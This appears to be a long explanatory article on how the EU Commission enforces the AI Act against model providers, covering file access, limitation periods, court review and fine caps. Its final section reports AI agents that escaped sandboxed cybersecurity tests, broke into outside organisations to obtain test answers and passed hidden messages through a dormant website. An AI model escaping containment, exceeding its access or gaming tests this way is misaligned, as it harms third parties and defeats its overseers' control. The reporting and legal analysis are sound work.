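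This makes some points difficult to argue. An outside expert may notice that a rival's tests were on a very different kind of product, but cannot show Larkfield's engineers the report and ask whether that explains the gap. The advisers have one week to request a redacted version for Larkfield, or access for additional outside advisers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when the defence cannot do without this wider access.

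In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document, or part of it, even from the advisers if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. The advisers also can't see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. If members of the panel had disagreed about whether Larkfield's model was dangerous, Larkfield would probably not learn of it from the file.

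CCIA Europe thought the draft gave outsiders too much access to the file, which can contain source code, and wanted the Commission to limit access to those who need to know. Its members could be either the accused company or the rival whose secrets are in the file. A company has one week to object to the disclosure of its secrets. CCIA Europe asked for extensions in cases with many documents, but the article on disclosure still doesn't provide for them.

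The Dutch company worries that Larkfield, whose model it depends on, could retaliate. Uuk asked the Commission to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default, but the final text contains no such rule. The company can claim that its identity is confidential information, which might keep its name out of the documents Larkfield receives, but Larkfield's outside advisers would normally still see the name.

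### Closing the case

After reading the reply, the Commission can fine Larkfield or close the case. It does not need the member states' approval to impose a fine and only has to inform the AI Board "as appropriate".

CCIA Europe objected to the rule that lets a complainant, here the Dutch company, comment before the Commission closes a case. It argued that the Commission should decide on the evidence it has. Uuk supported the rule because such companies have little commercial power over the model's provider. The Commission kept the rule, but complainants can do little more than try to persuade officials one last time, since the regulation gives them no access to the file.

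The Commission can later reopen the case, but the limitation period keeps running in the meantime.

### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the breach is a single act, such as sending a false answer, the period starts on the day of the act, but if the breach is continuing, it starts only when the breach ends. The five years therefore do not begin while Larkfield's documentation omits the failures.

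Suppose Larkfield corrects the documentation on 1 March 2028. If the Commission does nothing, it loses the power to fine that breach in March 2033. But any step in its investigation restarts the five years, including:

- a request for documents or other information;
- a request for access to the model for an evaluation;
- an invitation to a structured dialogue;
- the opening of proceedings.

A request for information on 1 June 2032 would give the Commission until June 2037. Another request in 2036 would add less than a year, because the limitation period ends at the latest after twice its normal length, in March 2038. Only time spent in court can extend that limit. If Larkfield challenges the fine and the case takes four years, the limitation period stops for those four years and the final deadline moves four years later. If the court annuls the decision, the Commission can then correct a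 procedural mistake and adopt a new one.

The Commission's list of steps is not complete, because the regulation refers to "any action" for the purpose of an investigation. Preliminary findings surely count as such an action. It is less clear whether an ordinary question in a technical compliance dialogue does, since the Office may ask it to understand a company's practices before it suspects any breach. The formal letters that Mätzler dates to 24 August 2026 count, at least for the conduct they were meant to investigate.

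CCIA Europe wanted a complete list, an absolute ceiling of ten years and a limitation period that pauses during an investigative step and then continues. Under the current rule, a single letter near the end of the period can almost double its length. Uuk welcomed the rule because complex investigations take time, and noted that EU competition law and the Digital Services Act also set five years. Ten years is a very long time in AI. A developer could have to answer questions about a model it retired eight years earlier, when most of the staff who worked on it have left.

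### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Compared with the draft, which PPC Land (2026) described in detail, the final text of 20 July contains several small concessions but keeps the main structure.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply to findings | 14 days | 21 days |
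| Length of the reply | 50 pages plus annexes | Unchanged |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Without those words, but still on open-ended grounds |
| Provider's objections to an outside expert | No procedure | Provider may send reasoned observations |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Experts must declare them |
| Live data from a provider's software | Commission chooses the method | Commission may first invite the provider to suggest another |
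| Limitation periods | Five years to fine, ceiling of ten, five years to collect | Unchanged |

The longer time to reply is the most useful change for providers, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, the minimum in EU competition cases, and up to two months in complex cases. The 21 days allow less time to prepare than they appear to, because Larkfield's advisers cannot start reading the file until the findings arrive, and the regulation doesn't pause the deadline while they settle the terms of disclosure. In a large case the Commission will probably have to grant more time, if only to protect its decision in court. The Commission did not adopt CCIA Europe's proposal for a waiver of the page limit.

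Civil society also got less than it asked for. Uuk wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation's results and to let researchers and campaign groups submit evidence during proceedings, as interested third parties can in competition cases. The final regulation provides for neither. Researchers can still send the Office a paper, but the Office has no duty to answer.

A second draft, which the Commission published in October 2026, covers cases about the AI systems that the Office supervises. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) reports that this draft also reserves full access to the file for outside advisers, names six steps that restart the five-year time limit for fines, and sets a ten-year ceiling. The Commission planned to adopt the draft by the end of the year. If Larkfield also offered a chatbot based on its own model, the Office could investigate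 the model and the chatbot under separate procedural rules. The Future of Life Institute again asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

### Review by the EU courts

Larkfield can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an institution made up of two courts, the General Court and the Court of Justice. The General Court hears the case first, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

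The EU treaties give Larkfield two months to challenge the decision, starting from the day the Commission notifies Larkfield of it, and the General Court's rules add ten days. The social network X seems to have used all of that time to challenge its fine under the Digital Services Act. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that the challenges reached the General Court on Monday 16 February 2026. The Commission had announced the fine on 5 December, so if it notified X that day, the deadline fell on a Sunday and moved to Monday. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases, one by X's operating and holding companies, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk.

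The court would examine two questions in Larkfield's case, with different powers over each. The first is whether Larkfield broke the law, and here the court can only uphold or annul the Commission's finding. It checks the facts and the law, but the EU courts have traditionally left the Commission some discretion on technical judgments, such as whether a risk assessment was thorough enough.

Article 101 gives the court "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount of the fine. It can cancel the fine or replace it with a lower or higher one, even if the Commission made no legal error in setting it. For example, if the General Court upheld the finding on documentation but annulled the one on risk assessment, it could reduce the fine itself without sending the case back to the Commission.

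Larkfield also takes a small risk by suing, because the court can raise the fine. In 2007 the General Court raised a fine on the chemical company BASF in a cartel case from €34.97 million to €35.02 million. Increases are so rare that the possibility would deter few companies. The court's unlimited jurisdiction covers only fines, so if Larkfield challenged an order to withdraw its model, the court could annul the order but not replace it with a milder one.

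### Paying while the case is in court

Suing does not suspend the fine. Article 108 of the EU's 2018 Financial Regulation, *Recovery of fines, other penalties or sanctions imposed by Union institutions*, requires a company that sues to either pay the fine provisionally or lodge a financial guarantee until it has exhausted all legal remedies. The European Parliament and Council have since replaced that law with *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024), which has an article with the same number and title.

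With a guarantee, a bank promises to pay if Larkfield loses. Larkfield keeps its cash but pays the bank a fee until the litigation ends, which can take many years. Larkfield could ask the General Court to suspend the obligation, but it would have to show that paying or finding a guarantee would cause serious and irreparable damage, which a prosperous AI company could very rarely do.

If Larkfield wins, the Commission has to repay the money with interest. In 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission owed Deutsche Telekom interest on the part of a competition fine that the General Court had cancelled. These interest payments can be large enough to strain the EU budget. A statement that the European Parliament (2024) published with the new Financial Regulation refers to a long-term solution for financing such interest after 2027.

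### Collecting from a company with no EU assets

Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to enforce it. Each attempt to collect the fine restarts that period, and the regulation sets no overall time limit, so the Commission can pursue an unpaid fine indefinitely.

A 2010 Council document, available on the EU Monitor website, describes the usual order for recovering money owed to the EU. The Commission first deducts the debt from anything the EU owes the debtor, such as a research grant. If that isn't enough, it can enforce its own decision under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A national authority only has to check that the decision is authentic, and bailiffs can then act on it much as they would on a national judgment.

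Larkfield has no office or bank account in the EU, but it may still have assets there that a national court can seize. Its European customers owe it money every month, and a court could order them to pay the Commission instead. Creditors can also seize an EU trademark. If Larkfield later opened a subsidiary in Dublin, they could seize its shares in that company too. The leading American developers already have European subsidiaries and customers, so they have little hope of avoiding a fine by keeping their assets outside the EU.

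Under Article 101, the Commission can fine only providers, so it cannot fine Larkfield's authorised representative in the EU in the company's place. Nothing in that article makes the representative liable for Larkfield's debt either.

To enforce a fine outside the EU, the Commission would need the help of foreign courts, and American courts would probably refuse. They have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and the model law on foreign judgments that California and many other states have adopted excludes fines. Data-protection authorities have the same difficulty with foreign companies, and the European Data Protection Board commissioned an outside legal study of the problem, *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023).

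The Commission's best leverage over Larkfield would then be access to the EU market. It cannot withdraw a model merely because a fine is unpaid, but it can restrict the model if the breach continues, and customers may avoid a supplier if a court could seize their payments to it. This leverage would hardly affect a developer that offers its model as a free download and earns nothing in Europe, which could ignore the fine for as long as it was willing to stay out of the EU.

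## How large a fine can be

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that cap is billions of euros. The Act gives the Commission little guidance on choosing an amount below the cap, and doesn't settle whether a parent company's turnover counts in calculating it.

### Four kinds of conduct, one cap

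In the current text of Article 101, which the European Commission publishes with the July 2026 amendments worked in, a provider can be fined for:

- breaching the Act's rules for model providers;
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

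The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission will often find this easy to show. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 case about a GDPR fine on a German property company, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking.

The Commission applied a similar standard in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined the social network X under the Digital Services Act. X argued that the rules were vague and new, and that there was no case law or official guidance. The Commission replied that companies must assess new duties carefully and comply with them from the day they apply, and that X was large enough to get legal advice. Model providers will probably make the same argument about terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity, but it will be weaker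 where the Code of Practice describes what to do.

Some commentary gives a lower cap for failures to cooperate. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that do not answer information requests or that deny access for an evaluation. Article 101 contains no lower cap, and the omnibus did not remove one. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu, which reproduces the earlier text, has the same single cap. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, using the 1% figure would understate the cap by €200 million.

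### What the cap comes to

If T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the formula is:

cap = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

Because 3% of €500 million is €15 million, the cap is €15 million for any company with a turnover of up to €500 million, however small. Above that, the cap is 3% of turnover. The table shows the cap for an imaginary start-up, for Larkfield (the imaginary American developer from the previous section, here with a turnover of €10 billion) and for three real companies.

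| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| Larkfield | €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.5 billion (€4 billion) | €120 million | €120 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $13 billion (€11.5 billion) | €345 million | €345 million |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $403 billion (€357 billion) | €10.7 billion | €10.7 billion |

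The conversions use the average exchange rate for 2025, about $1.13 to the euro. In the X case, the European Commission also used the European Central Bank's average for the relevant year. The turnover figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are approximate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is in the table on the assumption that the whole group's turnover counts.

Turnover means sales, so the cap does not depend on whether a company makes a profit. Alphabet could pay a fine of 3% of its turnover out of its profits, whereas a loss-making developer would have to use its investors' money.

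The Act does not say which event the "preceding" financial year must precede. In the X case, the Commission used the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases. If it does the same under the AI Act, the date of the decision can greatly affect the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. A fine on Anthropic in December 2026 could not exceed about €120 million, based on its 2025 turnover. A fine in January 2027 would depend on its 2026 turnover. If that were ten times as high, roughly the yearly rate at which Anthropic has grown since 2023, the cap for the same breach would be about €1.2 billion.

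The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, so a company that broke the rules while it was small could face a cap based on its later size. It could argue that a fine near that cap would be disproportionate to what it did at the time. A company whose sales have collapsed may not get a lower cap. *Britannia Alloys*, a 2007 competition case, involved a company that had sold its business and had no turnover left. The Court of Justice let the Commission base the cap on the company's last full year of normal trading.

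### Compared with other EU laws

| Law | Highest cap | For a company with €10 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model providers | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| GDPR | 4% or €20 million | €400 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €600 million |
| Competition law | 10% | €1 billion |

Where the table gives two limits, the higher one applies. The GDPR also has a lower tier of 2% or €10 million for breaches such as failing to keep personal data secure.

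The cap for model providers is therefore half the cap for the largest online platforms, even though the risks covered by the AI Act include biological weapons and loss of control over AI. But the AI Act allows larger fines for failures to cooperate. False or incomplete answers can draw a fine of up to 3% of turnover, compared with 1% under the Digital Services Act. A company can be fined as much for lying to the AI Office about a model as for the breach it was trying to hide, so in theory it gains nothing by lying to avoid a larger fine.

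These laws can also apply together. A developer that trains a model on personal data without a legal basis may be breaking the GDPR, and a data protection authority could fine it regardless of what the Commission decides under the AI Act.

### Whose turnover counts

Suppose Larkfield belongs to a cloud-computing group with a turnover of €200 billion. The cap is €300 million if only Larkfield's own sales count, and €6 billion if the group's sales count. If only the provider's own sales count, a group could also lower the cap to €15 million by moving its model into a subsidiary with hardly any sales.

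The Court of Justice has settled this question for the GDPR, whose preamble refers to the competition-law concept of an undertaking, an economic unit that can consist of several companies. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. It confirmed this in February 2025 in *ILVA*, a case about a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger retail group, and added that authorities should also consider the undertaking when they assess what the company can afford to pay. The size of a group can therefore raise the fine itself as well as the cap.

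The same reasoning would suit the AI Act, since a fine that a rich parent company would barely notice does not deter much. But the wording is less helpful to the Commission, because Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", whereas Article 99, on fines for AI systems, refers to that of an "undertaking". The omnibus's new rule on supervision, in the text that Osborne Clarke reprints, also mentions "providers forming part of the same undertaking", which suggests that a provider is one company within a group. The AI Act does not define turnover, whereas the Digital Services Act defines it through the EU's merger rules, which add together the sales of companies under common control.

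In the X case, the Commission went further than adding up turnover by treating the owners as part of the provider. It addressed the decision to X's Irish company, two holding companies and Elon Musk (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). It relied on a presumption from competition law that a company that owns all of another's shares controls how that other company behaves. The owner can try to rebut that presumption.

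One of the holding companies, X.AI Holdings, is contesting this approach in the General Court. It argues that "provider" does not cover everyone linked to a company through shares, and that the Commission cannot apply the doctrine of a single economic entity without a mandate from the legislature (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). If the court agrees, the Commission will find it very difficult to count a parent company's turnover under the AI Act. Even if the Commission wins, model providers could point out that the AI Act lacks the definition of turnover that the Commission relied on against X.

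The EU courts would probably count the group's turnover, because the narrower reading makes the cap so easy to avoid. But the Commission may not need to settle the question soon, because it could keep a first AI Act fine below 3% of the developer's own sales. It took a similar approach with X, which did not supply the turnover of Musk's other companies. The Commission noted that each fine was below 6% of the turnover of X's immediate holding company alone. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was not based on the revenues of Musk's wider business.

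Under the merger rules, an investor's sales count only if it controls the company, for example by holding more than half of the capital or voting rights, or by having the right to manage the company's affairs. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are well below half, so these investors' sales would normally not count.

### No discount for small companies

Article 99 lowers the maximum fine for small companies, but Article 101 does not. Under Article 99, which covers breaches involving AI systems, the maximum is usually the higher of the two limits, but for small and medium-sized enterprises it is the lower. The omnibus extended this to small mid-cap enterprises, which have fewer than 750 employees and, as a rule, a turnover of up to €150 million. The lower maximum applies only to fines "referred to in this Article", and Article 101 has no similar provision.

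If the start-up in the table had 300 employees, it could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, or 15% of its yearly sales, for a breach involving its model. The cap would be €3 million if it broke an ordinary rule on AI systems. A company with yearly sales of only €5 million could in theory be fined three times that amount for a missing copyright policy.

The Commission is very unlikely to go that far, because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, and the EU courts can reduce any that are not. A small European developer still has to rely on the judgment of officials and courts for protection that the Act explicitly gives the maker of a recruitment tool.

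### What moves a fine below the cap

Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take account of "proportionality and appropriateness". Article 99 has a much longer list for AI systems, including the company's size, the money it gained, how far it cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. The Commission can weigh these factors for models too, as part of proportionality, but no rule entitles a provider that reports its own breach to a lower fine.

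The X decision gives the best indication of how the Commission understands these terms, because the Digital Services Act uses nearly the same ones:

- **Nature.** The Commission rated X's deceptive "verified" badge as "particularly serious" because it broke a specific ban and directly harmed users. It rated the poor advertising archive and the barriers to researchers as "at least serious", since they broke procedural rules and harmed users only indirectly.
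- **Gravity.** It considered the number of users, the money X could have made from the breaches, and how large a fine had to be to deter a company with such resources.
- **Duration.** It described 27 months as a medium duration.

By this standard, a missing training summary would resemble X's poor archive, because both mainly prevent outsiders from checking what a company does. Releasing a model after ignoring evidence that it could help someone make a weapon would be much more serious. Reach is harder to measure for models than for platforms, because a model with few direct users may still run inside thousands of other companies' products.

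Measuring the duration of a breach raises a question specific to the AI Act, because the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) said that this delay did not affect the duties, and that from August 2026 it would enforce them with fines against providers that were "not fully compliant on that date". It could therefore try to count the first year towards the duration of a continuing breach. A provider would object that the Commission spent that year offering support rather than warnings. The quoted wording also suggests that a provider that corrected its breaches before August 2026 is unlikely to be fined for them.

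The Commission treated the newness of the Digital Services Act, and the fact that its decision against X was the first of its kind, as reasons to lower X's fine. The first provider to be fined under the AI Act can expect similar treatment. However, the decision does not show how much this reduced the fine, and X.AI Holdings claims in its lawsuit that the Commission failed to account for novelty at all.

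Article 101 also requires the Commission to take into account binding commitments under Article 93 and commitments in codes of practice, although the official text reads "shall also into account" and the omnibus did not restore the missing "take". The guidelines are more cautious, providing that the Commission may treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the provider has implemented them in line with the Code. Signing the Code is therefore not enough to reduce a fine. The Act does not specify that commitments can only lower a fine, so if a company signed the Code and then ignored it, the Commission might count the signature as evidence that the company knew what to do.

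### No published method

By early December 2026 the Commission had not published a method for calculating fines under the AI Act. Its proceedings regulation covers time limits and access to documents but not the amounts of fines. Two established methods with different starting points show how it could set them.

Under its 2006 guidelines for competition cases, the Commission takes the company's yearly sales of the products concerned in the European Economic Area, applies a percentage of up to 30% depending on how serious the infringement is, and multiplies the result by the number of years it lasted. For cartels, it adds a further 15% to 25% of a year's sales. It then adjusts the total for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, can raise it for very large companies, and checks it against the legal cap of 10%.

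The data protection authorities start from the legal maximum. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines, the starting amount is up to 10% of the maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium seriousness, and 20% to 100% for high seriousness. The authority can reduce this amount for smaller companies. It also adjusts the amount for the circumstances and checks that the result is within the cap and is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

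Suppose Larkfield earns €400 million a year in Europe from the model and the breach lasts two years. With a gravity percentage of 10%, the competition method gives a base amount of €80 million. If the data protection method used the AI Act's cap of €300 million, the starting amount would be between €30 million and €60 million for a breach of medium seriousness, and €60 million or more for a very serious one.

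The methods differ most for models that companies give away. A developer with no European sales from its model would have a base amount of zero under the competition method, however dangerous the model was. The data protection method would still produce a fine, because it uses the company's worldwide turnover or the fixed sum. It therefore fits the AI Act better, although the Commission officials who enforce the Act are more likely to know the competition method.

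In the X case, the Commission did not openly follow either method. It said it relied "by analogy" on the approach developed in competition cases, but the decision contains no base amount, percentage of sales or multiplication by years. The Commission discussed the factors and then set three fines, totalling €120 million. Eunews (2025) reported that officials in Brussels said the amount reflected the nature of the infringements, not the company's total turnover. The Commission published the decision in May 2026 (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026), but nobody outside it could work out why the fine was €45 million for the badge and €35 million for the archive.

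The Commission considers this lawful. It cites judgments in which the EU courts accepted that, where there are no guidelines, the Commission only has to state clearly which factors it considered. X.AI Holdings denies that the decision did even that. The Commission will probably use the same approach for its first fines under the AI Act. This would give the Commission more freedom and make it harder for companies to treat a fine as a predictable cost, but providers would struggle to tell whether the Commission had treated them like their competitors.

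### Several breaches at once

In the previous section's example, Larkfield omitted serious failures from both its documentation and its assessment of systemic risks. Article 101 allows "fines not exceeding 3%", which could mean that the cap applies to both breaches together or to each one separately.

The Commission will very likely choose the second approach. It fined X separately for each of three infringements and stated that the ceiling applied to each individually, as in competition law. Under this approach, Larkfield could face up to €600 million for its two breaches, and another €300 million if it also refused to let the Commission test the model. Under the GDPR, when a company breaks several rules through the same or linked uses of data, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious breach, but the AI Act has no such limit.

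The total must still be proportionate, and the Commission would have to show that the breaches are distinct. Larkfield could argue that the Commission is punishing it twice for one mistake because the Act requires the same information in two documents. When it fined X, the Commission noted that the three fines together were below 6% of turnover, although in its view they did not have to be.

### Daily penalties

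Article 101 and the proceedings regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, but neither clearly lets the Commission impose them. The references were most likely copied carelessly from the Digital Services Act, which has very similar rules on time limits. Those rules make sense there because that law provides for daily penalties.

The Commission could argue that Article 101 implies a power to impose the payment, because it tells the Commission how to set it. But the Court of Justice has required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for penalties since *Könecke*, a 1984 case about farm subsidies, and an implementing regulation cannot supply one that the Act lacks. The omnibus weakens the Commission's argument further, because it added a detailed power to impose daily penalties for AI systems but left Article 101 unchanged.

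### Penalties for AI systems

A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model is subject to both sets of rules. For the chatbot, the new Article 75c lets the AI Office impose daily payments as well as the penalties in Article 99. The last column shows what these would mean for Larkfield.

| Conduct involving an AI system | Cap | For Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million | €700 million |
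| Other breach, disobeyed order or broken commitment | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million |
| Continuing refusal, for example to admit inspectors | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day | about €1.4 million a day |

The rules for AI systems include the 1% tier that Article 101 lacks. If Larkfield gave the Office a false answer about its chatbot, the fine would be capped at €100 million, but a false answer about the underlying model could cost €300 million. However, the Office can use daily payments to obtain a document about the chatbot, but apparently not one about the model. After about seven months, those payments would exceed the €300 million cap on a single ordinary fine. The Office can also make a company repay the full cost of investigating a breach involving an AI system, but it has no such right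 for models.

If a single fault affects both an AI system and its underlying model, the Office could in principle pursue two cases. For example, if Larkfield's chatbot generated sexual images of real people without their consent, the company might have broken a prohibition on AI systems and, if the model poses systemic risk, also failed to assess that risk properly. EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same offence, but the Commission could argue that these are two offences because the duties differ. Under the omnibus recitals on a similar overlap with the Digital Services Act, authorities should take account of any final fine for the same conduct under other rules, so that the total stays proportionate to the seriousness of the infringements.

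## The first test case: AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first proceedings against a model provider may concern AI agents that attacked outside organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents in July 2026, and by early December the Commission was reportedly preparing cases against both. The main obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still protects a company once its agents have broken into someone else's systems.

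### The incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents had carried out the attack.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that block such work in its public products, and it ran the agents in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.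 According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they accessed a "limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* adds that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest dated from April. The article is unsigned, which makes it a weak source.

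More cases emerged in the following months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents passed messages to one another for two months in roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language website. Researchers also reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

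### The Commission's response from July to December

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) quotes Commission officials as saying that both companies told them about the incidents before making them public. Brando Benifei had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. He could still be right if he meant Hugging Face's own announcement and OpenAI contacted Brussels in the five days after it. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", which it gained the power to do on 2 August.

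The requests of 24 August covered much more than these incidents. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question is more pointed than anything in her August description of the requests.

On 14 October Euronews revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received letters requesting information about the incidents themselves. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the letters to October, so they were probably separate from the August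 round.

In November the Commission asked for more. Uuk summarises a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, in which a spokesperson said the questions concerned:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

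The question about numbers suggests that the Commission did not assume it had heard of every incident. That was reasonable, since outside researchers had found the German website and RubyGems cases.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote, the Commission had announced nothing further.

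The Commission had not opened a case under the proceedings regulation, though several outlets already call this an investigation, and in ordinary language it is one. Opening a case would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" concerning AI models before a company places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still in research or development.

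*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters of the German think tank CEP, applies this literally. It argues that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, so the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. Lawyers cited in the October coverage also doubted whether the Act covers testing at all. This position is strong on the wording alone, because an article of the Act outranks its preamble and the Commission's guidelines. But Küsters's description of an unreleased model fits only one of the two models that OpenAI named.

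Those who think the Act applies have three main arguments.

**The agents had left the test.** Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that nobody can read the Act "as creating a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. But this exception for real-world testing fits the case poorly. The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A company plans a test of that kind, whereas OpenAI had planned to keep its test out of the real world.

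A better version of the argument is that breaking into another company is not testing, so the exemption never covered it. OpenAI could answer that the Act regulates the actions of companies, not of agents, and that everything its staff did was part of a test.

**Internal use may count as placing a model on the market**, the Commission told MLex, adding that it would assess each incident individually. Recital 97 offers some support for this. Under the recital, a company has not placed its own model on the market if it uses the model for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, and people's rights are not affected. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products may therefore have placed that model on the market.

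This is much harder to say of a model that the company is only testing. The Act also requires supply on the EU market, and a test on American servers by American staff does not seem to meet that requirement. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a US address does not put a laboratory beyond the regulator's reach. That is true of a company that sells models in Europe, but the company has not necessarily supplied all its models there.

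**The duties cover a model's whole life cycle.** Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, or from its release or use. The preamble calls for cybersecurity protection "along the entire model lifecycle". A provider may also have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training has finished, which would make little sense if the Act applied only from release. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says the life cycle begins when a model's main training run starts.

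This is the most convincing of the three arguments, and apparently the one the Commission is considering. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is compatible with Article 2(8) if the exemption is read as temporary. A developer then has no obligations under Article 55 while a model is unreleased, but once it releases the model, its risk assessment must cover whatever went wrong during development. On this reading, the Commission could not fine OpenAI for the test itself, but it could ask whether OpenAI took proper account of the escape when it sold the model or continued to sell it.

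That would leave a gap for models that developers never release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the law would need an update if the exemption turned out to be that broad. In his view, the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when the public gets access to it. He also called the Commission's promise to decide case by case "not enough for legal certainty". Barry Scannell of the Irish law firm William Fry said the Act is not enough to regulate frontier models, partly because the AI Office cannot restrict a model on the European market. However, Article 93 gives the Commission that power.

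### Were the models already on the market?

DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released and is available in Europe. If OpenAI had released it before the agents broke out, the exemption would not cover tests of that model. The missing filters would hardly change this, because they are separate software and the model is the same without them.

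The timing is less favourable to the Commission, because much of the agents' misconduct must have happened before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. According to DW, OpenAI launched the model in July 2026, after the US government had asked it to wait. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and Küsters adds that the misconduct had gone on for roughly two months before it came to light. The Commission will need the exact date OpenAI first supplied GPT-5.6 in the EU, and records of what each model did and when.

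OpenAI has also said that the model chiefly responsible was the research model it never released. The Commission might still connect that model to a product, because its guidelines count everything a provider later develops from one main training run as part of the same model's life cycle. The Commission could therefore treat the research model and a model on sale in Europe as a single model if both came from the same run. This argument would be weak if OpenAI trained the research model separately.

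For Anthropic, the answer may differ between the three incidents. The unsigned article says they involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. Anthropic sells its Opus models widely, so the exemption would not cover a test of Opus 4.7 after the model's release. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, and the research model was presumably not released to anyone. The Commission may therefore have a good case over one break-in and almost none over another, even though the agents behaved similarly.

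### When a company must report an incident

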